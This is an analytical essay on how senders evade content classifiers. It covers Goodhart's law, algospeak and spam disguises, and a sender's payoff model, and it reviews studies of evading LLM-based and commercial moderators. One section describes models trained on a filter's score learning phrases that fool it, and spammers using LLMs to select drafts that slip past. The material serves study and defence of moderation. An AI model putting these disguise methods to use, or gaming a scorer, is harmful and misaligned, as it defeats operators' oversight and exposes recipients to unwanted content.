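# How senders evade content classifiers, and what those who run the filters can do

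## What a content filter measures, and why its accuracy falls once senders react

A content filter is software that lets some messages, posts or documents through and holds others back. Email providers use filters to catch spam, social networks use them to catch material that breaks their rules, and companies that train language models use them to screen text from the web. The operator runs the filter, the sender produces the content, and the recipient is the person it is meant to reach. Operators face far more content than people could read in advance, so they rely on a classifier, a program that scores each item by how likely it is to belong to a class such as spam.

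The score comes from features: properties of an item that a program can count or look up, such as the words in an email, the number of links or the sender's address. Naive Bayes, the standard spam classifier of the early 2000s and the one that Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, took as their test case, shows the arithmetic at its plainest. The operator starts with two piles of old mail, one spam and one legitimate, and counts how often each feature $x_i$ (say, the presence of a particular word) turns up in each pile. The score of a new message $x$ is then a sum:

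$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

A word ten times as common in the spam pile as in the legitimate pile adds about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten) to the total, and a word ten times as common in the legitimate pile subtracts the same amount. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each pile, which is false but convenient. Newer classifiers combine features in more complex ways, but they also produce a number.

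A content filter consists of a classifier, a threshold and an action. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for beginners in machine learning, describes a model that gives each email a probability of being spam between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and mail that scores above it goes to a separate folder. Two operators with the same classifier can therefore run very different filters, because they can choose different thresholds and actions.

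The filter can go wrong in two ways. A false positive, in Google's example, is a legitimate email in the spam folder, and a false negative is a spam email in the inbox. With the classifier fixed, moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. (The two rarely cost the same: Dalvi and colleagues set the penalty for a false positive at ten to a thousand times the penalty for a missed spam.)

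The naive Bayes score measures how closely the words of a message resemble those of past spam. The operator uses it as a proxy for whether the message is bad, because past messages with similar words tended to be bad. However, the sender chooses the words that determine the score.

### The same filter before and after senders adapt

If 1,000 of 10,000 messages are bad, a filter that catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones will deliver 50 bad messages and 8,910 good ones. About 0.6% of the 8,960 delivered messages are therefore bad.

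Then senders work out what the filter blocks and change their messages, and the catch rate drops to 60%. The filter hasn't changed and still blocks the same 90 good messages, but 400 bad ones now get through, making up 4.3% of the 9,310 messages delivered.

| | Before senders adapt | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad messages blocked | 950 | 600 |
| Bad messages delivered | 50 | 400 |
| Good messages blocked | 90 | 90 |
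| Good messages delivered | 8,910 | 8,910 |
| Bad share of delivered messages | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Bad share of blocked messages | 91% | 87% |
| Correct decisions, out of all 10,000 | 98.6% | 95.1% |

In general, if a share $b$ of all messages is bad, the filter catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly blocks a share $f$ of the good ones, then the bad share of delivered mail is

$$\frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r)+(1-b)(1-f)}$$

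The quantity that changed in the example is $r$. It depends on both the filter and the current mix of bad messages, which senders control, though people quote it as a property of the filter alone.

Recipients get eight times as much bad mail, but the figures an operator is most likely to watch barely change. Overall accuracy falls by three and a half points. In a sample of blocked messages, the operator finds that 87% were blocked correctly, down from 91%. The number of blocked messages drops from 1,040 to 690, which someone could easily mistake for a decrease in spam.

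Published figures can have the same blind spot. The European Commission's *dsa brings transparency* explains that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok reported that its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content before any person reviewed it, and that 97.6% of those automated decisions later proved accurate. The second figure covers only items on which the systems acted, so it could be just as high if they had missed a large amount of disguised material. The first figure presumably counts only the violating content that somebody found.

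### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, proposed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Scott Garrabrant later separated four mechanisms that people had grouped under Goodhart's law, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed them. The paper's basic model is a filter. A regulator has a goal $G$ but cannot observe it, so the regulator admits only the cases where an observable proxy $M$ is at least some threshold $c$. For spam, $M$ is how legitimate a message looks and $G$ is how legitimate it is.

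In the **regressional** variant, the proxy is the goal plus noise, $M=G+\text{noise}$. Items that score above a high threshold do so partly because of the noise, so on average they are worse than their scores suggest. This happens with any inexact proxy.

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) used a simple classifier that tells OpenWebText2, a collection of relatively good web pages, from Common Crawl, a raw scrape of the web. He filtered Common Crawl at six levels of strictness, discarding between 41% and 93% of documents, and trained a language model of 1.3 billion parameters on 40 GB of text from each level. As the filter became stricter, the models' average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. The example is slightly awkward here because nobody had written those pages to fool the classifier. Gao speculates that the fall in accuracy is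 regressional, meaning that selecting pages with high scores also selects for the classifier's errors.

That label seems only partly right. With independent, normally distributed noise, a stricter threshold still selects better items on average, though quality rises less than the scores do. Such noise therefore can't explain why stricter filtering would eventually make the selection worse. The **extremal** variant can, because it says that the relation between proxy and goal may be different at extreme values of the proxy than in the ordinary range. Gao's second experiment is some evidence for this explanation. He measured how much of the filtered text resembled books, and the share held roughly steady until he was discarding around 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share resembling biomedical abstracts dropped earlier. Mild filtering removed junk, but strict filtering favored pages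 that resembled one particular kind of web page, so it also discarded good text of other kinds.

Gao tested one classifier and one model size, so the turning point will not carry over to other filters. However, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) also finds a gap between score and quality. It examines classifier-based quality filters, which developers use for most state-of-the-art models, and concludes that they reliably improve results, but not by selecting text that more closely matches the high-quality reference text. Instead, the filters favour text that is very different from the low-quality bulk of the data.

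In the **causal** variant, the operator's own action breaks the link. Suppose an operator estimates false positives from recipients' corrections. The filter moves suspect mail to a folder that few people open, so recipients correct few of its mistakes, and the measured error rate falls although the filter has not improved. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same loop in crime prediction. Police patrol where a model predicts crime and find more of it there, and their findings become the model's next training data.

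*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes a more loosely related case, in which models trained on text heavily filtered for toxicity produced the least toxic writing but were also the worst at identifying toxicity. If an operator had taken clean output as a sign that a model could recognise toxic text, filtering would have made that sign less reliable.

The **adversarial** variant requires a second agent with its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant write the regulator's proxy as $M_R=G_R+X$, where $X$ is whatever raises the score without serving the goal. The other agent selects for $M_A=G_A\cdot X$, its own goal multiplied by the same $X$. In a spam filter, $X$ might be the number of words typical of office mail. A spammer has no reason to care about these words until the operator starts admitting messages because they contain them. The spammer then looks for messages that carry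 the advertisement and contain the words, so office vocabulary starts to correlate with spam among the messages that clear the threshold.

Dalvi and colleagues simulated senders reacting to a filter, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Their naive Bayes filter initially missed 94 of the spam messages and wrongly blocked 2 legitimate ones. When a simulated sender could add up to 20 words to each spam message, the same filter missed all 481. It still wrongly blocked only 2 legitimate messages, so an operator tracking only false positives would have seen no change. When the sender could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408. These results are close to a worst case, since the simulated sender knew every parameter of the classifier, and real senders mostly have to learn by trial and error.

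For a filter against bad content, the adversarial variant matters more than the other three mainly because the sender chooses where the errors fall. Without an adversary, a gap in the classifier that affects one spam message in a thousand lets through only that one. Once a sender has found the gap, messages that exploit it can make up most of the spam that arrives. Manheim's description of adversarial optimisation centres on the opponent's selection of cases that the victim's model handles badly. Manheim and Garrabrant note that an adversary can also use the other variants, by making regressional error worse, pushing cases into extremes where the proxy fails, or interfering with causes. A sender can therefore exploit a weakness that would have been only a nuisance in Gao's setting.

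Retraining the filter on recent examples does not solve the problem either. Operators have methods for this, which they use when data drift because vocabulary changes or new products appear. Dalvi and colleagues point out that such methods account for changes over time, but not for changes caused by the classifier itself. Spam does change this way, because a new filter gives senders a reason to write something else.

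### Does the law need an adversary?

In *The Goodhart Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, John Maxwell (2019) disputes a comparison, popular among AI alignment researchers, between Goodhart's law and adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker designs so that a classifier gets them wrong). He argues that in a Goodhart failure, the system picks an input to maximise something and may happen to choose one that it misjudges, whereas an adversary searches for the inputs that the system handles worst. On this view, the two phenomena share little more than the fact that classifiers make errors.

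He adds, following earlier authors, that any error leaves a classifier open to attack. If a classifier is 99% accurate, an attacker who has another that is 99.9% accurate, with unrelated errors, can search for inputs on which the two disagree. Only the weaker classifier is wrong on about 1% of inputs, and only the stronger one on about 0.1%, so roughly ten out of eleven disagreements give the attacker a working attack.

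The first argument has some force for an AI system that chooses its own actions, but much less for a filter, because somebody writes the spam. The sender searches for a message that gets a low spam score and still sells the product. This is optimisation of a proxy, done by the sender rather than by the people who run the filter. Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme can also accommodate Maxwell's observation, since three of its four variants need no adversary.

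Maxwell opens his post with a passage from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), and he shares their view that much work on adversarial examples lacked a motivating threat. Their complaint was narrower than his: they objected to research on defences against small changes to a given input, and they could find no compelling real attack that required the change to be undetectable. They pointed out that spam already has motivated attackers and defenders, and that a spammer may write anything that still delivers the advertisement. They put people who try to get objectionable images onto social networks in the same category. They also describe adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, a comparison Maxwell rejects.

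Maxwell is right that senders can in principle get past every filter in use, since all of them make some errors. But his argument leaves out how hard those errors are to exploit. His attacker has a better classifier, has access to the victim's, and can use whatever input turns up, whereas a spammer needs an input that still works as an advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that a faulty malware detector may still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for the attacker to change. A filter's protection therefore depends on how hard it is for senders to find its errors, and on how much of the message they must give up to use them.

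## What senders want, and what disguising a message costs them

Some of the content that reaches a filter comes from sources that don't change in response to it. The web pages in Gao's experiment existed before his classifier did, and the messages in an archive of old email have already been written. For a source like this, an operator can measure the catch rate on a good sample and expect that rate to hold until the mix of content changes for a reason unrelated to the filter.

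Other senders adapt because they benefit when their messages get past the filter. A spammer needs recipients to read an advertisement, and someone who spreads a false medical claim needs people to understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) base their account of evasion in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* on this motive. They assume that a bad actor on a large platform wants as many people as possible to understand the message and knows that software will screen it first. Such a sender would write plainly if plain writing got past the filter. Each change that helps the message pass may also keep some readers from understanding it, so the sender has a reason to limit the changes.

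Many people who disguise their writing, however, say that they break no rule at all.

### People who disguise harmless posts

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators with between 14,000 and 554,100 followers. All of them used algospeak, wording that people understand but automated moderation supposedly does not, such as "seggs" for "sex" or "unalive" for "dead". Most had received at least one penalty for harassment, dangerous acts or nudity. TikTok had taken down videos, stopped some of the creators from uploading and banned a few accounts.

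The creators said these penalties affected harmless material. A queer creator found that TikTok always removed videos containing a reclaimed anti-gay slur as hate speech, and switched to a letter and an emoji that sound like the slur. A book reviewer used an emoji when a plot involved murder, and a sex educator used a peach emoji. Each creator expected the filter to react to a word regardless of how the video used it, and so replaced the word.

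Some creators also suspected TikTok of shadowbanning, which means hiding a video without telling its maker. Others doubted that this happens, and one of them described algospeak as a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". So creators may be disguising some words to avoid rules that don't exist. The interviews can't show how often TikTok was wrong, since they contain only the creators' side, or how common algospeak is, since the researchers found their interviewees by searching for it. They do show that people who aren't spammers will study a filter and change their wording to get past it.

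The burden of disguising messages probably falls unevenly. In an interview with Diana Yates of the University of Illinois News Bureau, the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun called the practice "linguistic self-censorship". She said TikTok's moderation disproportionately affects people society already marginalises, because it sometimes suppresses posts that mention race, gender or sexuality.

Disguise is weaker evidence of bad intent than it looks. Suppose 2% of posts are harmful, and half of those use some disguise, compared with 5% of harmless posts. Disguise is then ten times as common among harmful posts, so a naive Bayes filter would count it heavily against a post. But out of 10,000 posts, 100 are harmful and disguised, and 490 are harmless and disguised, so about five out of six disguised posts are harmless. A filter that learns to block "le$bean" because bad actors also swap letters for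 symbols will mostly catch people talking about being lesbian.

Disguising innocent messages also hides the filter's mistakes. A sex educator who writes "seggs" keeps the video online, so the operator counts one fewer wrongful removal, although the filter has become no better at telling education from pornography. The creator has to do extra work instead, which moderation statistics don't record. One interviewee complained to Klug and colleagues about spending more time dodging the moderation bot than making something useful. Several others said they resented having to use algospeak at all, even though their audiences sometimes found it funny.

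### The sender's trade-off

Whatever the motive, anyone who disguises a message faces roughly the same problem. Fillies and colleagues write $d$ for the amount of change, starting from zero for the plain message. $U(d)$ is the share of recipients who can still work out the original meaning, and a version that no longer carries that meaning counts as understood by nobody. $D(d)$ is the probability that the detector flags the message. The sender picks the amount of change that makes the product of understanding and evasion as large as possible:

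$$d^*=\arg\max_{d\ge 0}\;U(d)\,\bigl(1-D(d)\bigr)$$

The product is the share of the intended audience that the sender can expect both to receive the message and to understand it. More change lowers $U$, which hurts the sender, and lowers $D$, which helps. Fillies and colleagues give both the same S-shaped form, the logistic curve. With a common slope $k$, and with midpoints $u$ and $m$ at which understanding and detection drop to one half, the curves are

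$$U(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{k(d-u)}},\qquad D(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{k(d-m)}}$$

This example assumes, for illustration only, a slope of 1.5, with understanding halving at $d=4$ and detection at $d=2$. The last two columns of the table show a better detector, for which detection halves at $d=4$.

| Amount of change, $d$ | Share who understand | Chance of evading the old detector | Payoff | Chance of evading the better detector | Payoff |
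| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.82 | **0.67** | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.50 | **0.25** |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

Against the old detector the sender does best at $d=3$ and reaches 67% of the audience. To see why it is 3, take the logarithm of the product and set its derivative to zero. The condition that comes out is $D(d)=1-U(d)$: the sender should keep changing the message until the chance of detection has fallen to the share of readers who no longer follow. With equal slopes, this happens exactly halfway between the two midpoints, and the payoff there is

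$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(u-m)/2}}\right)^{2}$$

So the sender's best payoff depends only on the slope and the gap $u-m$, the range of disguise in which people still understand the message but the detector no longer recognizes it. Once the better detector closes that gap, the best payoff is 0.25, whatever the slope.

The catch rate is a confusing measure of this improvement. If the operator tries the better detector on last month's messages, which all have $d=3$, the catch rate rises from 18% to 82%. Senders then move to $d=4$, and it falls to 50%. They regain less reach than that fall suggests, because half of the people who receive the new messages can't understand them. Reach fell from 67% to 15% and recovered only to 25%. An operator who measures only what gets through will overrate the detector before senders adapt, and may underrate it afterwards.

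Fillies and colleagues say that the best amount of change is typically just below the point at which most recipients stop understanding. In the logistic version with equal slopes, this holds only if the detector fails at a smaller amount of change than readers do. With the detector's midpoint at 6, the best $d$ is 5, well past the point where most readers stop understanding, and the payoff of 0.03 is probably too small to be worth the sender's time.

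Readers can also get better at understanding disguised messages. Fillies and colleagues use the psychologist Herbert Clark's idea of common ground, which is that people who share references and a history of conversation can understand more from less information. A group that has used the same code words for a year has a higher midpoint than strangers do. If regular followers' midpoint rises from 4 to 6, the payoff against the better detector returns to 0.67. A detector that works against a spammer who writes to strangers can therefore fail against a closed community.

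The formula counts only the loss of the message when a sender is caught, but TikTok's creators also risk their accounts. Suppose each detection loses the sender as much as a message that everybody understands would gain. The sender then maximises $U(1-D)-D$, and against the old detector the best amount of change rises from 3 to about 3.35. Account penalties therefore lead careful people to disguise their messages more, but have little effect on a spammer who opens a new account for every campaign. This is another reason innocent people may end up writing more strangely than spammers. The formula also assumes a fixed number of messages, although senders can respond to a filter by sending more or by giving up.

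### Measuring the two curves

Fillies and colleagues tried to measure both curves. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, and used only sentences that the language model GPT-4o classified as misinformation. The model also identified the six words in each sentence that mattered most to its classification. A researcher then altered those words one by one, starting with the most important, to produce five levels of change, from about 10% to about 50% of the sentence. The researcher did this with seven strategies, including respelling, abbreviation, emoji, paraphrase and code words, which produced 700 messages.

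Seven language models then served as both detector and reader. For detection, each model decided whether a message contained misinformation. For understanding, it tried to name the original word behind each altered one, and an answer counted only if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

Respelling kept the message readable but mostly failed to hide it. When letters were swapped for numbers or symbols, GPT-4o-mini (a smaller version of GPT-4o) still flagged more than 80% of the sentences at the highest level of change, and its ability to recover the words never dropped below half. Spellings that imitate a word's sound, such as "Kovit", gave a similar result. Such spellings follow old conventions that the models have learned.

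Code words had the opposite effect. All seven models stopped recovering the meaning of a sentence before they stopped being able to flag it. GPT-4o-mini missed half of the sentences at about 2.7 code words, and 80% at the fourth level. But a single code word reduced correct reconstruction to 40%, and the fitted curve puts the halfway point for understanding at 0.85 code words.

Fillies and colleagues don't report payoffs, but their fitted curves for GPT-4o-mini allow a rough estimate. Code words have a payoff of about 0.03 at best, hardly more than the plain sentence, and abbreviations about 0.28. This estimate doesn't fully explain why people use code words, since TikTok users write "accountant" for "sex worker" and "corn" for "porn", and their audiences apparently understand them.

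The most likely explanation is that the models had to interpret each code word from one short sentence, whereas a follower has seen "corn" in a hundred videos. The experiment therefore measured understanding with almost no common ground, the condition in which code words work worst. Fillies and colleagues say that they tested no people and that the work still needs human subjects. Because the same models acted as readers and detectors, the experiment also can't show how much a person's understanding of a message might differ from a classifier's.

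The scoring also penalizes correct readings of paraphrases. A reader who sees "pass away" in place of "die" and answers "perish" has understood, but fails the similarity test. Paraphrase had a halfway point of 0.76 words on GPT-4o-mini, even lower than code words, and much of that may come from the scoring. The paper concludes that moderators gain when senders move from paraphrase to more formal codes such as abbreviations, because detection improves and fewer people understand. But in its own measurements, all seven models could handle more abbreviations than paraphrases before understanding halved. Either abbreviations are easier to understand, which makes the conclusion doubtful, or the scoring is unfair to paraphrase and these figures can't support the conclusion.

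The exact thresholds are also somewhat suspect. For GPT-4o-mini and code words, one table puts the halfway point for detection at 2.71 and another at 3.70. The lower figure fits better with the other six models, which lie between 1.67 and 2.68. Mistral's and Qwen's models are quite different, but their thresholds for understanding are identical to four decimal places on five of the seven strategies, which would be a strange coincidence. The direction of the results is more believable than the exact figures, since the paper finds that detection falls steadily as the amount of change increases for most combinations of model and strategy.

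### When people do the reading

A disguise can fool classifiers while barely hindering human readers. *VertAttack* (2024) tested an attack that writes words vertically, using film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Paid volunteers judged whether each of 100 altered reviews was positive or negative, with no hint that they should read downwards. By majority vote of three readers per review, they were right 77% of the time, against 81% for the unaltered versions. Guessing would give 50%, so the readers kept 27 of the 31 points by which they had beaten chance. The automated classifiers scored between 7% and 26% on the altered reviews, far below chance.

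Labelling a message's sentiment is a fairly easy test of understanding. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they could recognise harmful expressions hidden in harmless text through layout and emphasis. More than 86% of readers could. Thirteen moderation systems, some of them commercial, detected fewer than 1% of the messages, and the attack needed only three queries to the detector per message. Under the formula of Fillies and colleagues, the payoff is around 0.85.

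That figure somewhat overstates how well an ordinary sender would do. Yang and colleagues first ran two rounds of user studies to find the layouts that people read most easily, while an ordinary sender would have to guess. The method also works only on platforms that keep the formatting intact. And readers only had to spot a harmful phrase in a block of text, whereas a sender may need them to follow an argument or want to buy something. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the picture of two curves that fall together.

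Using a single number $d$ wrongly assumes that a change is equally large for the classifier and for the reader. A text classifier processes a sequence of characters or word fragments, so breaking up a word or moving it to another line can change nearly all of its input, while a person looking at the screen still sees the word. Evasion makes a message harder to understand only to the extent that the classifier and the reader rely on the same cues. Fillies and colleagues come close to this themselves when they conclude that the signals for detection and for understanding are partly separate.

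How much alteration a reader can tolerate depends on more than the number of changed letters. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) lists the context, the position of the changes and the reader's background knowledge among the factors. In the study, people compared pairs of altered versions of the same word and chose the one that was easier to read. Models were then trained on their answers. One text-only model reached an F1 score of 0.89 at telling legible words from illegible ones. (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 would be perfect.) Senders could use such a model to check whether a disguised message is still legible without asking anyone, and operators could use it to ignore test messages that no recipient could read.

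A disguise also becomes less effective over time. Klug told journalism.co.uk, in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, that TikTok soon learns to detect a spelling such as "B00BS", and people then move on to new codes, images or gestures. A new code word evades the filter, but few readers know it. As it spreads, more readers learn it, and eventually the filter catches it. The sender benefits during the period when readers understand the word and the filter still misses it. A spammer who writes to strangers may never get that period, because the strangers have no occasion to learn the code, while a community can go through one code after another.

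### When a language model writes the content

The content may also come from a language model, as when a company uses one to draft replies to customers and filters the drafts before sending them. How the company uses the filter's scores largely determines whether the filter faces anything like an adversary.

If the company leaves the model unchanged and only chooses among its drafts, the model will still sometimes write a bad reply that the filter scores highly, but no more often than before. Choosing by score does raise the share of such replies among those the company sends, up to a limit. In *best-of-n sampling*, the company draws $n$ drafts and sends the one with the highest score. A reply is then at most $n$ times as likely to be sent as it would be with a single draft, because it must first appear among the $n$ drafts. If one draft in a million is bad but gets the highest possible score,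 a company that picks the best of 100 will send such a reply at most once in 10,000 times.

Training the model on the filter's score removes that limit, because each round makes the model more likely to write high-scoring drafts. If a phrase happens to fool the filter, training makes the model use it more often, and after enough rounds it can appear in every reply. This can happen without anyone intending it. As with spammers, the content changes in response to the filter's verdicts, so the catch rate from before the training no longer applies.

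Choosing the highest-scoring of many drafts relies on the existing correlation between score and quality, but training to raise the score can break that correlation. Suppose score and true quality are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5. The highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts will score about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and its quality will be about 1.6 standard deviations above average. Training could raise the typical score by the same 3.2 through better replies, or through polite phrases that the filter rewards but that don't improve quality.

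However, strict selection isn't safe even when the model is fixed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance in best-of-n sampling commonly rises and then falls as the number of drafts grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that the method over-optimises the score when $n$ is large. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises work in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised answers against an imperfect reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people would like them. The answers eventually got worse according to a stronger scorer, both when they trained the model that wrote the answers and when they only picked the best of many drafts. This fits Gao's earlier result with strictly filtered web pages.

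The two methods are also closer relatives than the contrast suggests. Developers usually add a penalty to the training for moving away from the original model. If $p_0(x)$ is the original probability of a draft $x$, $s(x)$ its score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, then perfect training would end at

$$p(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{s(x)/\beta}$$

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports earlier results that best-of-n sampling is asymptotically equivalent to training under a constraint of this kind. So penalised training has a limit too. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, it can shift the odds between two drafts by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With $\beta=0.02$ the factor is $e^{50}$, which is so large that the limit hardly matters. Choosing among drafts is safe partly because it gets expensive. To apply the pressure of 22,000 drafts this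 way, the company would have to pay for 22,000 drafts per reply, whereas it pays for training once.

A spammer also differs from a trained model in having to keep the advertisement in the message. A model that a company trains on the filter's score alone has no such content to preserve, and it can get a high score by writing harmless replies, as the company intended. Training may still push it towards replies that the filter misjudges, but it doesn't reward bad content in particular.

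That changes if the training also rewards something that conflicts with the filter. Say the company rewards replies that lead to a sale, and the filter blocks exaggerated claims. If exaggeration sells, the highest total reward goes to replies that exaggerate in ways the filter misses. As with spam, the message has to get past the filter and still work, but here working means making a sale rather than being understood. The comparison with an adversary seems fair in that case, but rather strained when the filter's score is the only reward.

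A fixed model doesn't protect the filter's operator if a spammer is using it. The spammer can ask an ordinary language model for 100 versions of an advertisement and send the one with the lowest spam score. This is the same procedure as the company's best-of-100, but the company chooses from mostly decent replies, while all of the spammer's drafts are advertisements, so each one that passes is a mistake by the filter.

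## How content is disguised: misspelling, rewording, added noise and change of format

A filter scores a message in several steps, and a sender only has to disrupt one of them. For an email that offers a "money back guarantee", the filter may first compare the whole message with known spam (exact matching). If it finds no match, it extracts the text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (tokenisation). A naive Bayes classifier then looks up each token's weight and adds the weights, while a language model uses the tokens together to estimate what the message means.

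Senders disguise messages in four broad ways. They misspell words, replace them with other words, add unrelated material, or use a format that the filter reads badly. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, describes three of these in early spam. At first, spam had subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which mail programs could easily recognise. When filters began to search message bodies too, spammers put punctuation inside words ("Mo|ney Back Guaran|tee!"), split words with invisible code, and scattered ordinary words and nonsense through the text. Fawcett doesn't mention rewording, perhaps because an advertisement has to name what it sells.

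Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, counted disguises in 2,000 real messages from four collections: tweets, British text-message spam, comments on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and abusive posts from the Chinese internet. Three people read every message. By majority vote, they labelled 1,476 as toxic, a category that included spam, and found a deliberate disguise in 121 of those.

| Method | Example | Share of the 121 messages |
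| --- | --- | --- |
| Word that sounds the same | "Nite" for "Night" | 36.4% |
| Abbreviation | "ASAP" | 15.7% |
| Switch of language | "Hola" for "Hello" | 14.9% |
| Extra characters in a word | "Hellooo" | 13.2% |
| Look-alike character | "α" for "a" | 12.3% |
| Masked character | "y\*ur" for "your" | 7.4% |
| Space inside a word | "Hell o" | 6.6% |
| One character split into two | "VV" for "W" | 5.0% |
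| Swapped characters | "Waether" | 4.1% |
| Harmless text around the message | An advertisement inside a sports report | 2.5% |
| Two characters merged into one | "Eam" for "Earn" | 0.8% |

The shares add up to 118.9%, or about 144 disguises in 121 messages, so some messages must have had more than one. Roughly 104 of the 144 were misspellings of some kind. However, the count is biased towards disguises that are easy to spot, such as "Waether", over well-chosen code words and smooth paraphrases, which look like ordinary writing. Text hidden in images couldn't appear because the collections contained only text.

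### Misspelling

The simplest classifiers treat each word as a string of characters, so a naive Bayes filter may have a high weight for "money" but none for "mo|ney". Adding a space can have the same effect, since "Hell o" becomes two tokens, neither of which is "Hello". Newer language models can process an unfamiliar word by splitting it into fragments from their vocabulary, but the fragments can be misleading. Wang, Huang and colleagues give the example of "helllo", which such a model splits into "hell" and "lo".

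Look-alike characters defeat word lookup in a similar way. A Greek alpha and a Latin "a" look nearly the same on a screen, so the reader usually doesn't have to decode anything. But computers store the two letters under different codes, so a program that compares codes treats a word as unrelated to the original when one letter is swapped for the other.

Spelling by sound is slightly harder to read, because the reader has to sound out the word to recognise it. It can also be harder for a program to reverse. A program can spot "nite" as a misspelling, but "dye" in place of "die" is a real word that usually appears in harmless messages. Sound-alikes were by far the most common method in the sample, probably partly because the sample included Chinese messages and many Chinese characters share a pronunciation.

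Wang, Huang and colleagues then took toxic messages that commercial moderation products had caught, disguised them, and submitted them again. The abuse detectors of the Chinese companies Baidu and Huawei caught every message with spaces inside words, but Baidu's missed 27% of those with sound-alikes and Huawei's missed 77%. This is probably because a program can strip out stray spaces and symbols before it scores a message, but has no such obvious sign that a word is a sound-alike.

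Google's detector missed 68% of the messages with split words, while its two rivals missed none. The difference may be due to language, because the numbers of test messages suggest that Google's product was tested on English text and the other two on Chinese. Chinese normally has no spaces between words, so a filter can delete every space and lose nothing, but doing the same to English would run all the words together. The products have probably changed since 2023, so these miss rates may not apply to the current versions.

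Senders often misspell words to evade filters because people can still read them easily. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) surveys psychology research which found that people read misspelt text without much effort, sometimes without noticing the errors, and can read words whose inner letters are in the wrong order. People also misspell by accident, or write "wooow" for emphasis, so an odd spelling doesn't by itself show that someone is hiding something.

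### Retries in Roblox chat

Chat on Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users, gives a view of how senders arrive at a disguise, which a collection of finished messages can't show. Roblox replaces disallowed text with hash marks, often in only part of a message, and the player can try again a few seconds later.

For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded the chat windows of four popular games in 2024 and 2025. They extracted about 2 million messages from 105,214 users and found that Roblox had masked at least part of roughly 4% of the messages. To study evasion, they read 12,612 messages from 94 users who each had at least seven masked messages.

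These users often responded to the hash marks by rewriting the message. After Roblox masked one whole message, its sender wrote "what's your" on one line and "n@me" on the next. Others shortened words or tried several variants in a row, apparently to find out what the filter would accept. Roblox masked a name at the end of one user's sentence, but let it through when the user moved it to the start. The spelling was the same both times, so the filter's decision seems to have depended on the words around the name.

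The most frequent method was to spread a message over several lines. A space inside a word interferes with tokenisation, but splitting a message exploits a more basic limitation. The filter checks each line largely by itself, so it can miss a harmful message made up of harmless lines. The other players read the lines in order, as they would any chat, so they can easily follow the message unless somebody else's lines get in between.

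Masking a word doesn't always hide it, either. Roblox leaves the rest of the sentence visible, so a reader can often guess the missing word even though nobody has disguised the message.

The study can't show how common retrying is, because Kaushik and Hasan deliberately chose users with many masked messages. They also give no shares for the different methods. Some of the apparent disguises may be accidental. Kaushik and Hasan extracted the text from video with software that recognises letters in images, which sometimes made errors (one quoted message has "mv" for "my"), and young players misspell words without meaning to. One of the listed code words is a swear word reduced to its first letter and the digit 4. But they mention that their software often read Roblox's hash marks as 4s, so this may be a swear word that Roblox had partly masked.

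### Rewording

A sender can also spell everything correctly but choose different words. A synonym defeats word lookup because it is less strongly associated with unwanted content than the word it replaces. A code word, such as "corn" for "porn", can also defeat a model that estimates meaning, because the sentence has an ordinary reading, but the recipient has to know the code. Abbreviations are similar, although a reader can sometimes work them out from the context.

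Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) point out in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* that ordinary synonyms disguise abuse poorly, because a milder word also makes the insult milder. They used a program to replace words in offensive tweets with substitutes that classifiers were less likely to recognise, and paid readers to judge 50 of the results. By majority vote, 70% of the altered tweets were easy to read, against 74% of the originals, a difference of only two tweets. But only 62% of the altered tweets kept their full meaning.

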